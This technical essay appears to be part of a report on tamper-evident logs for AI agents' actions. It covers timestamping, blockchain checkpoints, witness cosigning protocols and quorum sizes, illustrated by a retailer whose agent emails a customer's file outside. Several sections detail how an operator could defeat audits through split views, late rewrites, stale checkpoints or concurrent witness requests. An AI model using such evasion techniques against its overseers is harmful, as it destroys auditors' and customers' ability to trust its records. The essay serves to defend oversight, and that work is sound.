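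The harness could also send the checkpoint before the action. It would write an entry for the proposed email, send a checkpoint that covers it, wait for the holder's receipt and then send the email. *CATP* does the local part of this, writing each decision to disk before it lets the action go ahead. Its checks and writes add about 85 milliseconds to a tool call. Waiting for an outside holder would add a network round trip, which seems an acceptable delay for an action as hard to undo as sending an email.

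A checkpoint shows that its entries existed by the time it arrived, but not when they were written. If one arrives on 5 June, an entry in it dated 3 June could have been written as late as 5 June, just before the retailer sent the checkpoint. Haber and Stornetta make the same point about documents in general. When time passes between writing and stamping, a timestamp is evidence only against backdating to before the stamp.

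### Who could hold the checkpoint

Almost anyone outside the retailer could hold its checkpoints. The candidates differ in how far a verifier has to trust them, what remains if the operator goes bankrupt or wipes its disks, what they reveal to outsiders, and how much they cost.

The retailer's reply to the customer, action 8, could carry a checkpoint covering entries 1 to 7, which include the email. This costs almost nothing. A customer who keeps the message does not need to trust anyone else, and a court can check the retailer's signature on it. But customers delete messages, and most would not know what the extra lines were for. The checkpoint also reveals the log's size, which gives each customer some idea of how busy the agent is.

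The retailer can send a hash to a **timestamping service**, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service doesn't need to keep any records, so the retailer may hold the only copy of the proof. The customer or regulator should therefore receive a copy when the timestamp is issued. The service will sign any hash it receives, so a retailer that prepared two versions of its log in June could get valid June timestamps for both.

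A dishonest service could put a false date on a hash. Haber and Stornetta's answer was to link the timestamps. Each certificate contains details of the one before it, and the service tells each client who came next. Somebody who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which should contain the disputed hash, and can continue along the line for as long as they like. To backdate a document, the service would have to alter certificates that other clients already hold, or invent a line of fake clients long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. (Their paper also has a scheme in which randomly chosen users sign instead of a central service.)

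**A cloud provider's write-once storage.** The retailer uploads its log to storage that the provider's rules prevent anyone from overwriting for a fixed number of years. Unlike the other options, this usually preserves the entries, not just a hash of them. The verifier has to trust the provider, including its record of when each file arrived, because the retailer could later upload a second log to a new account. If the retailer collapses, somebody has to keep paying for the storage. The log contains customers' data, so the retailer should encrypt it before uploading it, and then somebody else needs a copy of the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

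The retailer keeps its action log private and submits only the checkpoints to a public log that anyone can download. Every reader who keeps a copy becomes another holder of the checkpoints. The public can see how often the retailer sends checkpoints but can't read the action log's entries. *Notarized Agents* (2026) also puts receipts of an agent's actions on a public log, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read them.

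Whoever runs the public log could still cheat by showing different versions of it to different readers, which is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues accept that their rules alone don't prevent this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as "a trusted third party".

A **blockchain** is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, following rules that make old records very hard to change. The verifier doesn't have to trust any single company but does rely on the network to keep running and preserve its history. For each batch of entries, Bindschaedler and colleagues write only a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root, so nobody can read the entries from the ledger or use it to recover any that the operator has lost. Brömme warns that if a company has many agents and each writes to the blockchain separately, the order of the records depends on fees and delays,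 so the log has to number the actions itself.

Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of their method depends on "the reliable availability of certain hash values". Printing a hash in a newspaper helps keep it available because old newspapers are easy to find. The company Surety has used their ideas since 1995, and a 2020 Decentralized Thoughts blog post, *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document*, has photographs of Haber in 2018 holding a New York Times with the current hash circled in red. To change that hash, a forger would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

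One printed hash can cover thousands of clients, because the service can combine their hashes before printing. But printing is slow, and a dishonest service that printed a hash once a week could still rearrange anything from the past few days. Printing therefore works best as a check on a timestamping service that issues certificates faster.

| Holder | Whom or what the verifier must trust | What remains if the operator fails | What others can see | Cost |
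|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The customer's record-keeping | The checkpoint, if the customer kept it | Log size, to the customer | Almost none |
| Timestamping service | The service's honesty, clock and key | The timestamp, if an outsider has a copy | A hash, to the service | Low |
| Write-once cloud storage | The provider | Often the full log, while somebody pays | The entries, to the provider, unless encrypted | Storage fees |
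| Public log | The log's operator | The checkpoint, if others copy the log | Hashes and their timing, to everyone | Low |
| Blockchain | The network's continued operation | The root, but no entries | Hashes, their timing and the sender's account, to everyone | About 0.2 to 6 cents per checkpoint |
| Newspaper | Libraries and archives | The printed hash | A hash, to everyone | An advertisement, shared by many clients |

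### The price of a blockchain

The blockchain costs come from the *Agent Flight Recorder*. At the end of each batch, its software sends the new root to a contract, a program of about 30 lines that runs on the blockchain. The contract stores the root, the sender's account, the batch number and the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues based their estimates on Ethereum, which charges for such work in units called gas. Over 100 transactions on a test network, they measured an average of 91,800 gas per checkpoint.

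They then converted gas into dollars, assuming a gas price of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and an ether price of 2,500 dollars:

91,800 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ × 2,500 = 6.885 dollars per checkpoint

A log of 100,000 entries in batches of 100 needs 1,000 checkpoints, at a projected cost of 6,885 dollars on Ethereum's main chain. The projected cost is about 2.30 dollars on a layer 2, a cheaper network that handles transactions separately and settles them on the main chain, assuming a gas price of 0.01 gwei. Smaller batches shorten the rewrite window but raise the cost in proportion.

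| Entries per batch | Window at one entry per second | Main chain | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The main-chain figures look far too high for 2026. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), on Ethereum's website, gives a gas price of around 0.15 gwei on 5 May and daily averages near 0.5 gwei through April. Ether has also fallen, to about 1,400 dollars on 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *Ether’s $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026). At 0.5 gwei and 1,400 dollars per ether, a checkpoint costs about 6.4 cents. The log previously estimated at 6,885 dollars then costs about 64 dollars, or about 19 dollars at 0.15 gwei.

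*Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (Ambrosia and Mizrach, 2026) found that between January 2024 and March 2026 the median fee fell from over 2 dollars to under 2 cents on the main chain, and from 5 cents to 0.15 cents on layer 2 networks. A checkpoint probably uses more gas than a typical transaction, but the *Flight Recorder*'s layer 2 estimate of 0.23 cents fits these figures well.

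Lower main-chain fees change the choice between the main chain and a layer 2 network. Many layer 2 networks depend on a single computer, the sequencer, to order transactions. If it fails or rejects a checkpoint, the operator has to wait or submit the transaction through the main chain. Avoiding that dependence used to cost thousands of dollars. The retailer with 20,000 entries a day would now pay about 1.50 dollars a day for hourly checkpoints on the main chain, or about 13 dollars a day for a checkpoint every hundred entries. Fees can rise again quickly, so an operator that relies on low fees should decide in advance what to do when they rise.

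### Whether a blockchain needs prior agreement

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements: no outside checkpoint, a signed digest, a public log, a timestamping authority and their own blockchain design. They conclude that only the blockchain lets two parties settle a dispute without first agreeing on whose infrastructure to trust. They reasoned from the designs and did not build or measure the alternatives.

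The argument has some force. Two companies whose agents have dealt with each other may find after an accident that each kept its checkpoints with a service the other distrusts. If they had used a public blockchain, both companies could read the checkpoints and neither could alter them.

But suppose the retailer plans ahead. In June it opens two blockchain accounts. It publishes the roots of its real log under account A, and the roots of a second log, from which its software has removed every email to an outside address, under account B. When the customer complains, the retailer presents the second log and says B is its account. The entries match B's roots, which date from June, and nothing on the blockchain connects the retailer with A. On a layer 2 network, the second set of checkpoints costs the retailer another couple of dollars per 100,000 entries.

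The *Flight Recorder* offers a partial answer, in which each operator announces its contract and account through another channel, such as a signed manifest. Within one account, the first root for each batch number counts, and a conflicting later one is evidence of misbehaviour. This works once everybody knows the account. But the retailer can sign two manifests as easily as two logs, so an outsider has to hold the manifest before the dispute begins.

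*Catena*, by Tomescu and Devadas, links a log's checkpoints through Bitcoin transactions. Each checkpoint sits in a transaction that spends an output of the previous one, so an operator that wanted to split the log into two branches would have to spend the same output twice, which Bitcoin's network is designed to prevent. A verifier still has to know which transaction the log started from, because the operator could start two logs.

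The parties need to agree in advance which blockchain contract and account they will recognize. This is easier than choosing an institution they both trust, and a line in their written agreement is enough. Even without that line, the blockchain stops a retailer that decides to cheat only after the complaint arrives, because by then it is too late to publish a root in June.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the alternatives. In September, a regulator can accept a June timestamp from a service it already trusts, even if nobody mentioned that service in June. The comparison leaves out printed hashes, which need no more agreement than a blockchain does.

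Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the parties need a separate arrangement for the entries themselves, since a root is useless to a verifier who can't obtain the log. In a few sentences, the retailer's contract with its customers could name the account that counts, set the longest permitted gap between checkpoints, and say who keeps an encrypted copy of the entries and the means to read them.

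## What a witness checks before it signs

An auditor who keeps a checkpoint can detect whether a retailer later changes the log the auditor saw. The checkpoint is much less useful if the retailer keeps two logs from the start and gives the auditor checkpoints from one and the customer checkpoints from the other. This is a split view, which Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018) call a partitioning attack in *Gossiping in CT*. They note that, in the extreme case, every reader could have a different log.

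The retailer in the refund run has a fairly good reason to try this. The auditor can compare the log with the mail server's records, so a log without the email would look suspicious. But the auditor sees thousands of emails with attachments and can't tell that this one went to the wrong place. The customer would know immediately, but can't look at the mail server. So the retailer shows the auditor the real log and makes a second one for the customer:

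| | Auditor's log | Customer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1–4 | As they happened | The same |
| Entry 5 | Emails the customer's file outside | Looks up the refund rules again |
| Entries 6–8 | As they happened | The same |
| Checkpoint | Size 8, root R | Size 8, root S |

The roots differ because entry 5 does. The retailer signs both checkpoints and sends each to its reader.

The agent then handles another ticket in four actions, which the retailer adds to both logs. Because these entries are identical in both, the retailer can send both readers the same consistency proof, [9–12], and it will pass against R for the auditor and against S for the customer. (If every entry also contains the hash of the one before, the two proofs differ, and the retailer has to compute both.) The retailer can keep doing this for years. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that a server can always do this to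 clients that talk only to it, by keeping a separate log for each client and handling every request on that log honestly.

The retailer does have to split the log within the rewrite window, before it sends out the first checkpoint that covers entry 5.

### Comparing checkpoints

The auditor and the customer could expose the retailer by comparing their checkpoints once. If both checkpoints were for the same log size, they would show that the retailer had signed two different roots for the same log. If the sizes differed, the auditor and the customer could ask for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which the retailer couldn't produce.

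Researchers call this exchange *gossip*. The designers of Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates, were counting on all clients, mostly web browsers, to swap checkpoints with one another. They left the method to a separate document, which Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) calls "vigorous handwaving".

Nordberg and colleagues tried to write that document and proposed three channels. Browsers could return the logs' signed promises to the websites they came from, which would pass them on to auditors. Browsers could also use websites as a common pool for exchanging checkpoints. Or users could pick an auditor they trusted with their browsing history and have the browser report to it directly. The draft expired in July 2018, and Educated Guesswork reports no known browser implementation of gossip.

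Browsers have no ordinary way to find and contact one another, so somebody would have had to build one. Privacy was a harder problem. Sharing a log's promise to include a certificate reveals which website the user visited. Even a checkpoint can identify somebody, because a log's operator could give one user a rare checkpoint and recognise it wherever it turned up later. Nordberg and colleagues proposed sharing only recent checkpoints, and only from logs that don't issue them too often, so that many people would hold the same ones.

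*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed having routers and similar equipment collect the checkpoints that crossed the network unencrypted. A log can't easily tell which users are behind such equipment, so it would risk exposure whenever it showed different users different versions of the log. But network operators would have had to install the system. Chrome eventually adopted a more modest check, in which the browser samples a small share of connections and asks Google whether the log's promise is known to it. According to Educated Guesswork, this catches some cheating after the fact, but it makes Google the guarantor.

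Gossip might work better for some action logs. Five companies that use the same vendor's agent could email one another their checkpoints every Friday. But the retailer's customers don't know one another or the auditor, and only the retailer knows them all. The customer with the doctored log also has no particular reason to compare checkpoints with others, since nothing in the log looks wrong.

### The request and the checks

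In 2020 Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed having a few outside services, called witnesses, make the comparison. Each witness stores the checkpoints it has accepted from a log and accepts a new one only if it extends them. A verifier then only needs to check that enough witnesses have signed its checkpoint, without having to find the other readers.

In that design, verifiers collected the signatures directly from the witnesses. Most current services instead follow the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* (tlog-witness) from C2SP, a community project for cryptography specifications. Under this protocol, the log's operator asks each witness for a cosignature and attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint, so a verifier can check everything offline.

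A witness has a name, a signing key and a list of the logs it serves, with the public keys it trusts for each. It has to remember only one checkpoint per log, the last one it cosigned. When the refund log grows from 8 entries to 12, the retailer sends the witness a request like this, with the hashes and the signature in words:

```
old 8
(hash [9–12])

retailer.example/support-agent
12
(root hash [1–12])

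— retailer.example/support-agent (retailer's signature)
```

The first line gives the size that the retailer believes the witness last saw. The consistency proof follows, here a single hash and never more than 63. The rest is the new checkpoint, which starts with the log's name. The witness then runs these checks:

| Check | Reply if it fails |
|---|---|
| The witness serves a log of this name | 404, not found |
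| The checkpoint has a valid signature from a key the witness trusts for this log | 403, forbidden |
| The old size is no larger than the new size | 400, bad request |
| The old size matches the last checkpoint the witness cosigned for this log | 409, conflict, with the correct size |
| If the two sizes are equal, the roots are equal too | 409, conflict |
| The consistency proof leads from the stored root to the new one | 422, unprocessable |

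If the request passes, the witness stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one and returns its cosignature, which includes the time.

Now the retailer tries to get both of its logs cosigned. It submits the auditor's checkpoint first, with size 8 and root R, and the witness signs. Then it submits the customer's checkpoint, also of size 8 but with root S, and the witness refuses because the roots differ. The retailer could wait until both logs have 12 entries and try again with the customer's log. The witness would combine [9–12] with the R in its memory, get a root that doesn't match the one on the checkpoint, and refuse again. Because the customer's log never gets this witness's cosignature, the witness helps customers only if they reject logs that lack it.

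The specification lets the witness keep a refused request if the signature was valid, because the request may be evidence of misconduct. A failed proof is weaker evidence than two different signed roots for the same log size, since a software fault could make a proof fail.

If the retailer had submitted the customer's log first, the witness would have cosigned that doctored version and rejected the real one, because it holds the retailer to the first history it receives, whether or not that history is true. The auditor would have been left with an uncosigned log and would ideally have questioned it.

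The retailer could also register its two logs under different names. A witness keeps a separate record for each name, so it would cosign both. The customer and the auditor must therefore each know in advance which name and key belong to the support agent's log, just as they would have to know the right account on a blockchain.

These checks add little delay. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated their version with a 100-millisecond delay for every message between parties. In two of their three settings, enough witnesses accepted a new checkpoint in 300 and 480 milliseconds. The third, with few witnesses that were often offline, took about three seconds because the server had to keep retrying. Checking a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds, so nearly all the delay came from the network. Their protocol needs three messages because the witness first tells the server which checkpoint it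 holds. In the C2SP version, the retailer guesses which checkpoint the witness holds, and two messages are enough if the guess is right. A harness that waits for a cosignature before it sends a customer's file to an outside address would therefore usually be delayed by well under a second.

### Storing before signing

A witness is useful only as long as it keeps a record of what it has signed, so the specification requires it to store the new checkpoint before it replies.

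If a witness cosigned before saving, it might sign the 12-entry checkpoint and then lose power before storing it. After restarting, it would still have only the 8-entry checkpoint on record. The retailer could submit a different 12-entry log, with other actions in places 9 to 12, and get a second valid cosignature. Two verifiers would then hold conflicting logs, each with a genuine signature from the same honest witness.

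If the witness stores the new size before it replies, a crash between the two steps does no harm. In that case the witness has stored size 12, but the retailer never received the reply. When the retailer repeats the request with "old 8", the witness answers that the size is now 12. The retailer then resubmits the same checkpoint with "old 12", the roots match, and the witness returns its cosignature.

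Losing memory causes the same trouble on a larger scale. If a witness's owner restores it from a week-old backup, the retailer can rewrite the past week's entries and have the new version cosigned. If the witness has lost everything, it treats the log as new and accepts the first checkpoint without proof. The documentation for *Witness* (2025), a widely used program for running a witness, calls this trust on first use. This is unavoidable when a log is new, but a witness that has lost its memory should retire its key and start again under another name, so that verifiers don't mistake its new signatures for a continuation of the old ones.

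The last danger comes from handling two requests at once. Say the witness remembers 8 entries, and the retailer sends request A for a 10-entry checkpoint and request B for a 12-entry one:

1. The witness checks A against size 8, and it passes.
2. The witness checks B against size 8, and it passes too.
3. It stores 12 and cosigns B.
4. It stores 10 and cosigns A.

The witness no longer has a record of entries 11 and 12, so the retailer can replace them. A retailer that knew about the flaw could exploit it more effectively by sending two different 12-entry logs at the same instant. Both are valid extensions of the first eight entries, so a witness that checked both before saving either checkpoint would sign both. To prevent this, the specification requires the witness to compare the old size and save the new checkpoint in one indivisible step. The second request then fails because its old size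 no longer matches the saved one.

The retailer chooses when to send its requests and can try as often as it likes, so it could trigger a bug that needs such precise timing. In ordinary software, a bug like this could often be tolerated.

### What one cosignature means

The companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, defines what the witness signs. In the older of its two formats, the witness signs a fixed header, the time, and the checkpoint's text, which includes the log's name, size and root. By signing, the witness states that, at that time, the largest consistent checkpoint it had observed for the log of that name had this root. An operator can add extra lines to its checkpoint, such as a note that an auditor approved the log. In the older format, the signature covers those lines too, but the witness makes no statement about them unless the witness's owner says otherwise.

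The newer format uses ML-DSA-44 signatures, which are secure against quantum computers but take 2,420 bytes instead of 64. The specification recommends them for new deployments, and the extra two kilobytes seem worthwhile for a log that a court might read in ten years.

A verifier often has only one cosignature from a given witness. In *Meaning of a single cosignature?* (November 2022), Niels Möller, a developer at Sigsum, asked what a single cosignature means on its own. Sigsum is a free software project that runs public logs of software signatures. A series of cosignatures from the same witness shows that everything in the earlier trees is still in the later ones, but a verifier with only one can't know whether the witness had ever seen the log before.

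Rasmus Dahlberg, another Sigsum developer, offered this reading: "From my local vantage point, the log's state is append-only". Dahlberg conceded that the claim is trivial for a witness's first checkpoint, and added that a split view could still exist. The cosignature means only that nobody has presented one to this witness.

Möller was not quite persuaded. A pair of cosignatures says something about the log, in Möller's view, but a single one is really about the witness. It shows that the witness has seen the entry and would notice if the log tried to drop it later. In a later message, Möller broke the meaning into three claims by the witness:

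1. I have observed this tree, published by this log.
2. At the stated time, it was the most recent one I had seen from this log.
3. It includes every entry from this log that I have ever cosigned.

Möller thought the first claim mattered most to somebody deciding whether to install a software update. That person cares about what happens from now on, and the claim shows that the log has published the update in a way that is hard to "un-publish". If the update turns out to be malicious, nobody can quietly remove the evidence.

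The customer in the refund case is checking past events. If the retailer produces its log in September with one cosignature, also from September, the witness may have first seen the log that week, and the retailer could have written every entry in August. A cosignature from the day of the refund would show that the log existed in that form by then, and if the witness is honest, every later version it cosigned contains the same eight entries. So for an action log, the date of a cosignature matters about as much as its presence, and the operator should keep old cosignatures as well as the latest.

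The witness receives only a name, a size and some hashes, so it can't read the entries, and none of the three claims is about their contents. A retailer that kept a single log but falsely recorded the email as a second look at the refund rules could still get every witness to cosign that log. The retailer could even do without entries. A witness requires no proof on first contact, so the retailer could send 32 random bytes and call them the root of an eight-entry log.

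A witness can promise more than this. The cosignature specification gives the example of a witness that also keeps a full copy of the log. Verifiers have to learn about such promises separately, because the promises are tied to the witness's key and don't appear in the signature.

Some designs for AI logs use "witness" to mean something different. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for logging multi-agent AI systems, places "witnesses" at five points that an agent must pass through to act, such as tool calls and messages to other agents. These witnesses record what the agent does. A reader who sees "witnessed log" in a vendor's brochure may need to check which kind it means.

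### Who reads the entries

Somebody therefore has to read the log. In Certificate Transparency, *monitors* do this, checking the entries for anything that shouldn't be there. A domain owner, for instance, can look for certificates they never requested. Witnesses can't do this kind of checking. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* illustrates this with a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate, but it can help ensure that the people who can tell are looking at the same log as everybody else. Unlike a monitor, a witness doesn't need to understand the entries, so one witness can serve all kinds of logs.

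Anyone can monitor a public certificate log, but the retailer's log contains customers' data, so only someone with permission to read it, such as an auditor under contract, could monitor it. Customers could also check the entries about themselves, which they understand better than an auditor would. The customer in the refund run could check entry 5 at a glance.

The auditor and the customer have to rely on at least some of the same witnesses. If their sets of witnesses don't overlap, Möller points out, the log can show each set a different tree and nobody will notice. The retailer would send its real log to the auditor's witnesses and the doctored one to the customer's. Möller suggested making this harder by having the log commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking. In the C2SP protocol, however, the retailer contacts the witnesses itself and always knows which one it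 is talking to, so the protection has to come from which witnesses each verifier requires and how many.

An operator can also mislead a monitor without splitting the log. The retailer sends the auditor a checkpoint that covers entries 1 to 4 and then keeps sending the same one, as if the agent had been idle ever since, while the witnesses cosign all eight entries. The auditor never reads about the email, yet everything the retailer has signed belongs to one consistent log. The design notes for Sigsum (2021) describe this attack and a slower version in which the log passes on new checkpoints but always lags behind. They also note that there would be no misbehaviour to prove afterwards.

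This is a good reason for witnesses to add the time. The auditor can reject any checkpoint whose newest cosignature is more than, say, an hour old. If the agent really has been idle, the retailer resubmits the four-entry checkpoint, and the witness signs it again with the current time. If the witness has already cosigned a checkpoint with eight entries, it won't sign the four-entry one, so the retailer can't get the fresh cosignature the auditor requires.

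The specification does not yet define how monitors should get their checkpoints, and marks the mechanism as "to do". It requires that a log be unable to separate monitors from other readers, either by splitting the tree or by serving an old one, and suggests that monitors may need more cosignatures than ordinary clients. Until the mechanism is defined, an auditor of an action log should write the maximum age of a cosignature into the contract.

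The formal results also depend on someone reading the log. Meiklejohn and colleagues proved that their protocol prevents a split view between a client and an honest *mirror*, a party with its own copy of all the entries, if both consult the same witnesses. If nobody outside the retailer has the entries, the cosignatures still fix a sequence of hashes, but no outsider knows what the hashes stand for.

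### Witness services in 2025 and 2026

People already use software for this, though mostly for software releases. The first sizeable effort was OmniWitness, from Google's TrustFabric team. According to transparency.dev, volunteers used it to watch several public logs, including those for Go software packages and Android system images. Keeping every volunteer's software and list of logs up to date proved difficult. The team then built a small dedicated device, the ArmoredWitness, and placed 15 with custodians around the world. The documentation for *Witness* shows a checkpoint of the log for Google's Pixel phones at 611 entries, with cosignatures from two of these devices.

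The newer Witness Network is a public scheme that lets operators avoid approaching each witness separately. An operator applies to add its log to a shared list, which participating witnesses fetch automatically. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, for example, describes a service that fetches the list every 15 minutes.

Most of the witnesses that take these lists are for testing. By April 2026 Google had a development witness and a steadier staging witness, and was still preparing one for production. It said that nobody should rely on the development witness "for any reason" and that it might be reset without notice. In late November 2026, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, a page from a small network company, listed two similar witnesses. The company's production witness was under construction, with no launch date.

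| Who runs it | Running | What the operator promises |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Development and staging | Best effort; no resets of the staging witness without good reason |
| IPng Networks | Testing and staging | Best effort; support until December 2029 |
| Geomys | Staging | Monitoring, but nobody on call; plans to keep it going |
| Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN, Tillitis | One production witness each, for Sigsum | Sigsum's built-in rules rely on them |

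Sigsum is the furthest along. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes its first ready-made set of rules for production use, which names two logs and three witnesses. The developers of age, a file encryption tool, use these rules to let people verify their releases. Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness that the three companies running the witnesses have the same parent company.

Capacity shouldn't be a problem. IPng Networks tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. The name of one of the Witness Network's lists suggests room for 4,000 logs and ten requests a second in total, or one request per log every 400 seconds. The retailer, with 20,000 entries a day and a checkpoint every hundred entries, would send one request every 432 seconds on average. That just fits, but it wouldn't if the retailer also wanted a cosignature before every risky action on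 a busy afternoon.

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have public witnesses cosign its agents' action logs. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* proposes publishing its encrypted receipts on a log with witness cosignatures, and includes timings for the cryptography. *HANSARD* proposes continuously publishing the roots of its records to a public log. Neither reports that an operator has used the design on its own agents.

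Engineering is probably not what keeps AI companies from using outside witnesses. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a live service for looking up encryption keys that uses a public log to keep its own operator honest. Adding the log took fewer than 500 lines of code. An AI company could keep its entries private and send witnesses only sizes and hashes. It would lose the ability to revise its logs unnoticed, and so far no customer or regulator seems to have made an AI company give that up.

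## Setting how many witnesses must sign

A single honest witness can stop the retailer from showing different logs to different verifiers. But a verifier who relies on one witness cannot get a cosignature while that witness is offline, and has no protection if the witness's owner is helping the retailer. Verifiers therefore list several witnesses and require cosignatures from a certain number of them, called the quorum. Rudberg's example is three out of five.

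Let N be the number of witnesses on the list, Q the quorum, and F the number that collude with the operator. A colluding witness signs whatever the operator sends it, including two conflicting logs.

### Why two quorums overlap

Suppose there are ten witnesses and the quorum is eight. The retailer wants the auditor to accept the log with the email and the customer to accept the log without it. It needs eight cosignatures on each log, 16 in all, but there are only ten witnesses, so at least six of them have to sign both. In general, two quorums share at least

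2Q − N

witnesses. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting logs, so all the witnesses that sign both must be colluding. A split view is therefore impossible as long as

F < 2Q − N

An operator with exactly 2Q − N colluders can succeed. With six colluders, the retailer shows the real log to two of the four honest witnesses and the doctored log to the other two. The six colluders sign both, so each log gets eight cosignatures. With five colluders, one of the logs gets at most seven.

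A bare majority gives little protection. In January 2025 the Sigsum developers discussed requiring signatures from 8 of 15 witnesses for one of their logs, with ArmoredWitness devices as the witnesses. Here 2Q − N is 1, and Niels Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one device could get two conflicting versions of the log signed, by showing each version to a different seven honest devices and having the compromised device sign both. He still thought the rule was a reasonable starting point, because the easiest attack was probably through the devices' software updates, which could compromise all of them as easily as one.

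Dahlberg (2025), who had proposed the rule, replied that it was for people verifying signatures and that a monitor should behave differently. A monitor could, for instance, require more cosignatures. If one reader requires Q₁ of the N witnesses and another requires Q₂, their quorums share at least Q₁ + Q₂ − N witnesses. With 15 witnesses, a customer who requires 8 and an auditor who requires 14 share at least seven, so at least seven witnesses must collude with the retailer to deceive the customer about anything the auditor has read. An auditor who reads the log once a week can usually wait for the slower witnesses.

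### The published proof and its assumptions

Meiklejohn and colleagues proved the same bound as Lemma 4.1 of their paper, in a different notation. They write the number of witnesses as N = VF + 1, so that V is roughly the number of witnesses per colluder, and set the quorum at

Q = (V + 1)F/2 + 1

Doubling this gives

2Q = (V + 1)F + 2 = (VF + 1) + F + 1 = N + F + 1

so 2Q − N equals F + 1. Two quorums then share at least one witness more than the number of colluders, and that witness must be honest. With V = 3, there are 3F + 1 witnesses and the quorum is 2F + 1, or just over two-thirds. If verifiers require every witness to sign, the protection holds even when all but one collude.

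This honest witness in both quorums is what the proof relies on to rule out a split view between a client and a mirror, which holds a full copy of the log. The witness has checked an unbroken series of consistency proofs from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. So if the customer has accepted an entry that is missing from the auditor's copy, the retailer must have found two inputs with the same hash, or forged a consistency proof or an inclusion proof, all of which should be infeasible.

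The proof assumes that nobody can forge a witness's signature. A witness whose key is stolen effectively becomes a colluder, even if its owner is honest. So does a witness that loses its memory.

The proof also assumes that both readers use the same list of witnesses. Suppose the auditor and the customer each have a list of ten witnesses and a quorum of eight, but their lists share only six names. That makes 14 witnesses in total, so the two quorums are only guaranteed to share 8 + 8 − 14 = 2 witnesses, instead of the six guaranteed when the lists are identical. The retailer would prefer to give each reader a different list, which is a good reason for its contracts to name the witnesses, their keys and the quorum.

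Lists also have to change as witnesses close and new ones open. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave that problem to future research. Sigsum's practice is never to change a set of rules after release and to publish any new list under a new name. But Rudberg notes that a file installed on a user's own computer overrides the built-in rules of the same name, so two people can still use one name for different lists.

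The value of F depends on whom the verifier suspects. Coproduct's *Split-Trust* describes how an operator can run its own quorum of witnesses across different regions, cloud providers and keys. This can stop an intruder who takes over one region from rolling back the log. But if the verifier suspects the operator, which runs all the witnesses, F equals N and no quorum is large enough.

### What a small quorum can still do

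A quorum too small to prevent a split view can still make it hard to keep a false log secret. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, designed the CoSi system around this weaker guarantee. They assume that an authority, such as a company that issues web certificates, may collude with up to f of its witnesses, and that the person checking a signature may be unable to contact anyone the attacker doesn't control. If that person requires f + 1 cosignatures, at least one comes from an honest witness.

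The attacker therefore can't use a false statement without showing it to an honest witness, which ideally publishes everything it signs. Syta and colleagues had in mind thieves and governments that want to use an authority's key in secret, and the risk of exposure may well deter them.

An operator can still split its log under this rule. Take ten witnesses, three colluders and a quorum of four:

| | Signs the auditor's log | Signs the customer's log |
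|---|---|---|
| Witnesses 1–3 (colluding) | Yes | Yes |
| Witness 4 (honest) | Yes | No |
| Witness 5 (honest) | No | Yes |
| Witnesses 6–10 (honest) | Not asked | Not asked |
| Cosignatures | 4 | 4 |

A different honest witness has seen each log, so no honest witness has seen both. The retailer could even make seven different logs, one for each honest witness. If all ten witnesses were honest, it could still make two, since four could sign one log and another four the other. (The formula gives 2Q − N = −2.) Syta and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and add that a quorum of 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 witnesses prevents it.

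Someone can still discover the split by comparing what the witnesses have signed. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, relies partly on such comparisons. If a browser accepts a certificate with a cosignature from any one of three services, the draft recommends that monitors check the checkpoints held by all three. This takes little work, because a monitor reads the entries only once and can then use consistency proofs to confirm that the services have the same log.

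Browser makers can revoke the disputed certificates after discovering a split. The retailer's customer can't get a leaked file back, but would have two conflicting checkpoints signed by the retailer. CoSi's witnesses can also examine the statements they sign, whereas the witnesses of a private action log see only a size and a hash, so they can reveal a second log but not what the retailer changed in it. For an action log, a quorum large enough to prevent a split seems well worth the few extra signatures.

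### Planned splits and late rewrites

A retailer that splits its log has to prepare both versions before the witnesses sign either. Suppose instead that the retailer behaves honestly in June and gets all ten witnesses to cosign the log that contains the email. In September the customer complains, and the retailer decides to remove the email. Every honest witness has a record of the original log and will refuse to sign the altered one, so with a quorum of eight, the retailer needs eight colluding witnesses.

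There are cases in between, because some witnesses may never have seen the original. Let s be the number that have cosigned it. The other N − s will sign the rewritten log in good faith, since it doesn't contradict anything they have seen. The retailer has to get the rest of its quorum from witnesses that signed the original, and the number that must collude is at least

Q + s − N

or none if this is negative. If the retailer sent the original to only eight of the ten witnesses, s is 8 and the formula gives six, the same as for a planned split. If all ten signed, it gives eight.

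An operator should therefore keep sending each checkpoint to the remaining witnesses after it has a quorum. The agent can act as soon as the eighth cosignature arrives, without waiting for the other two. A dishonest retailer would stop at eight so that the other two witnesses could still sign a conflicting checkpoint, so the auditor should occasionally ask for cosignatures from all ten.

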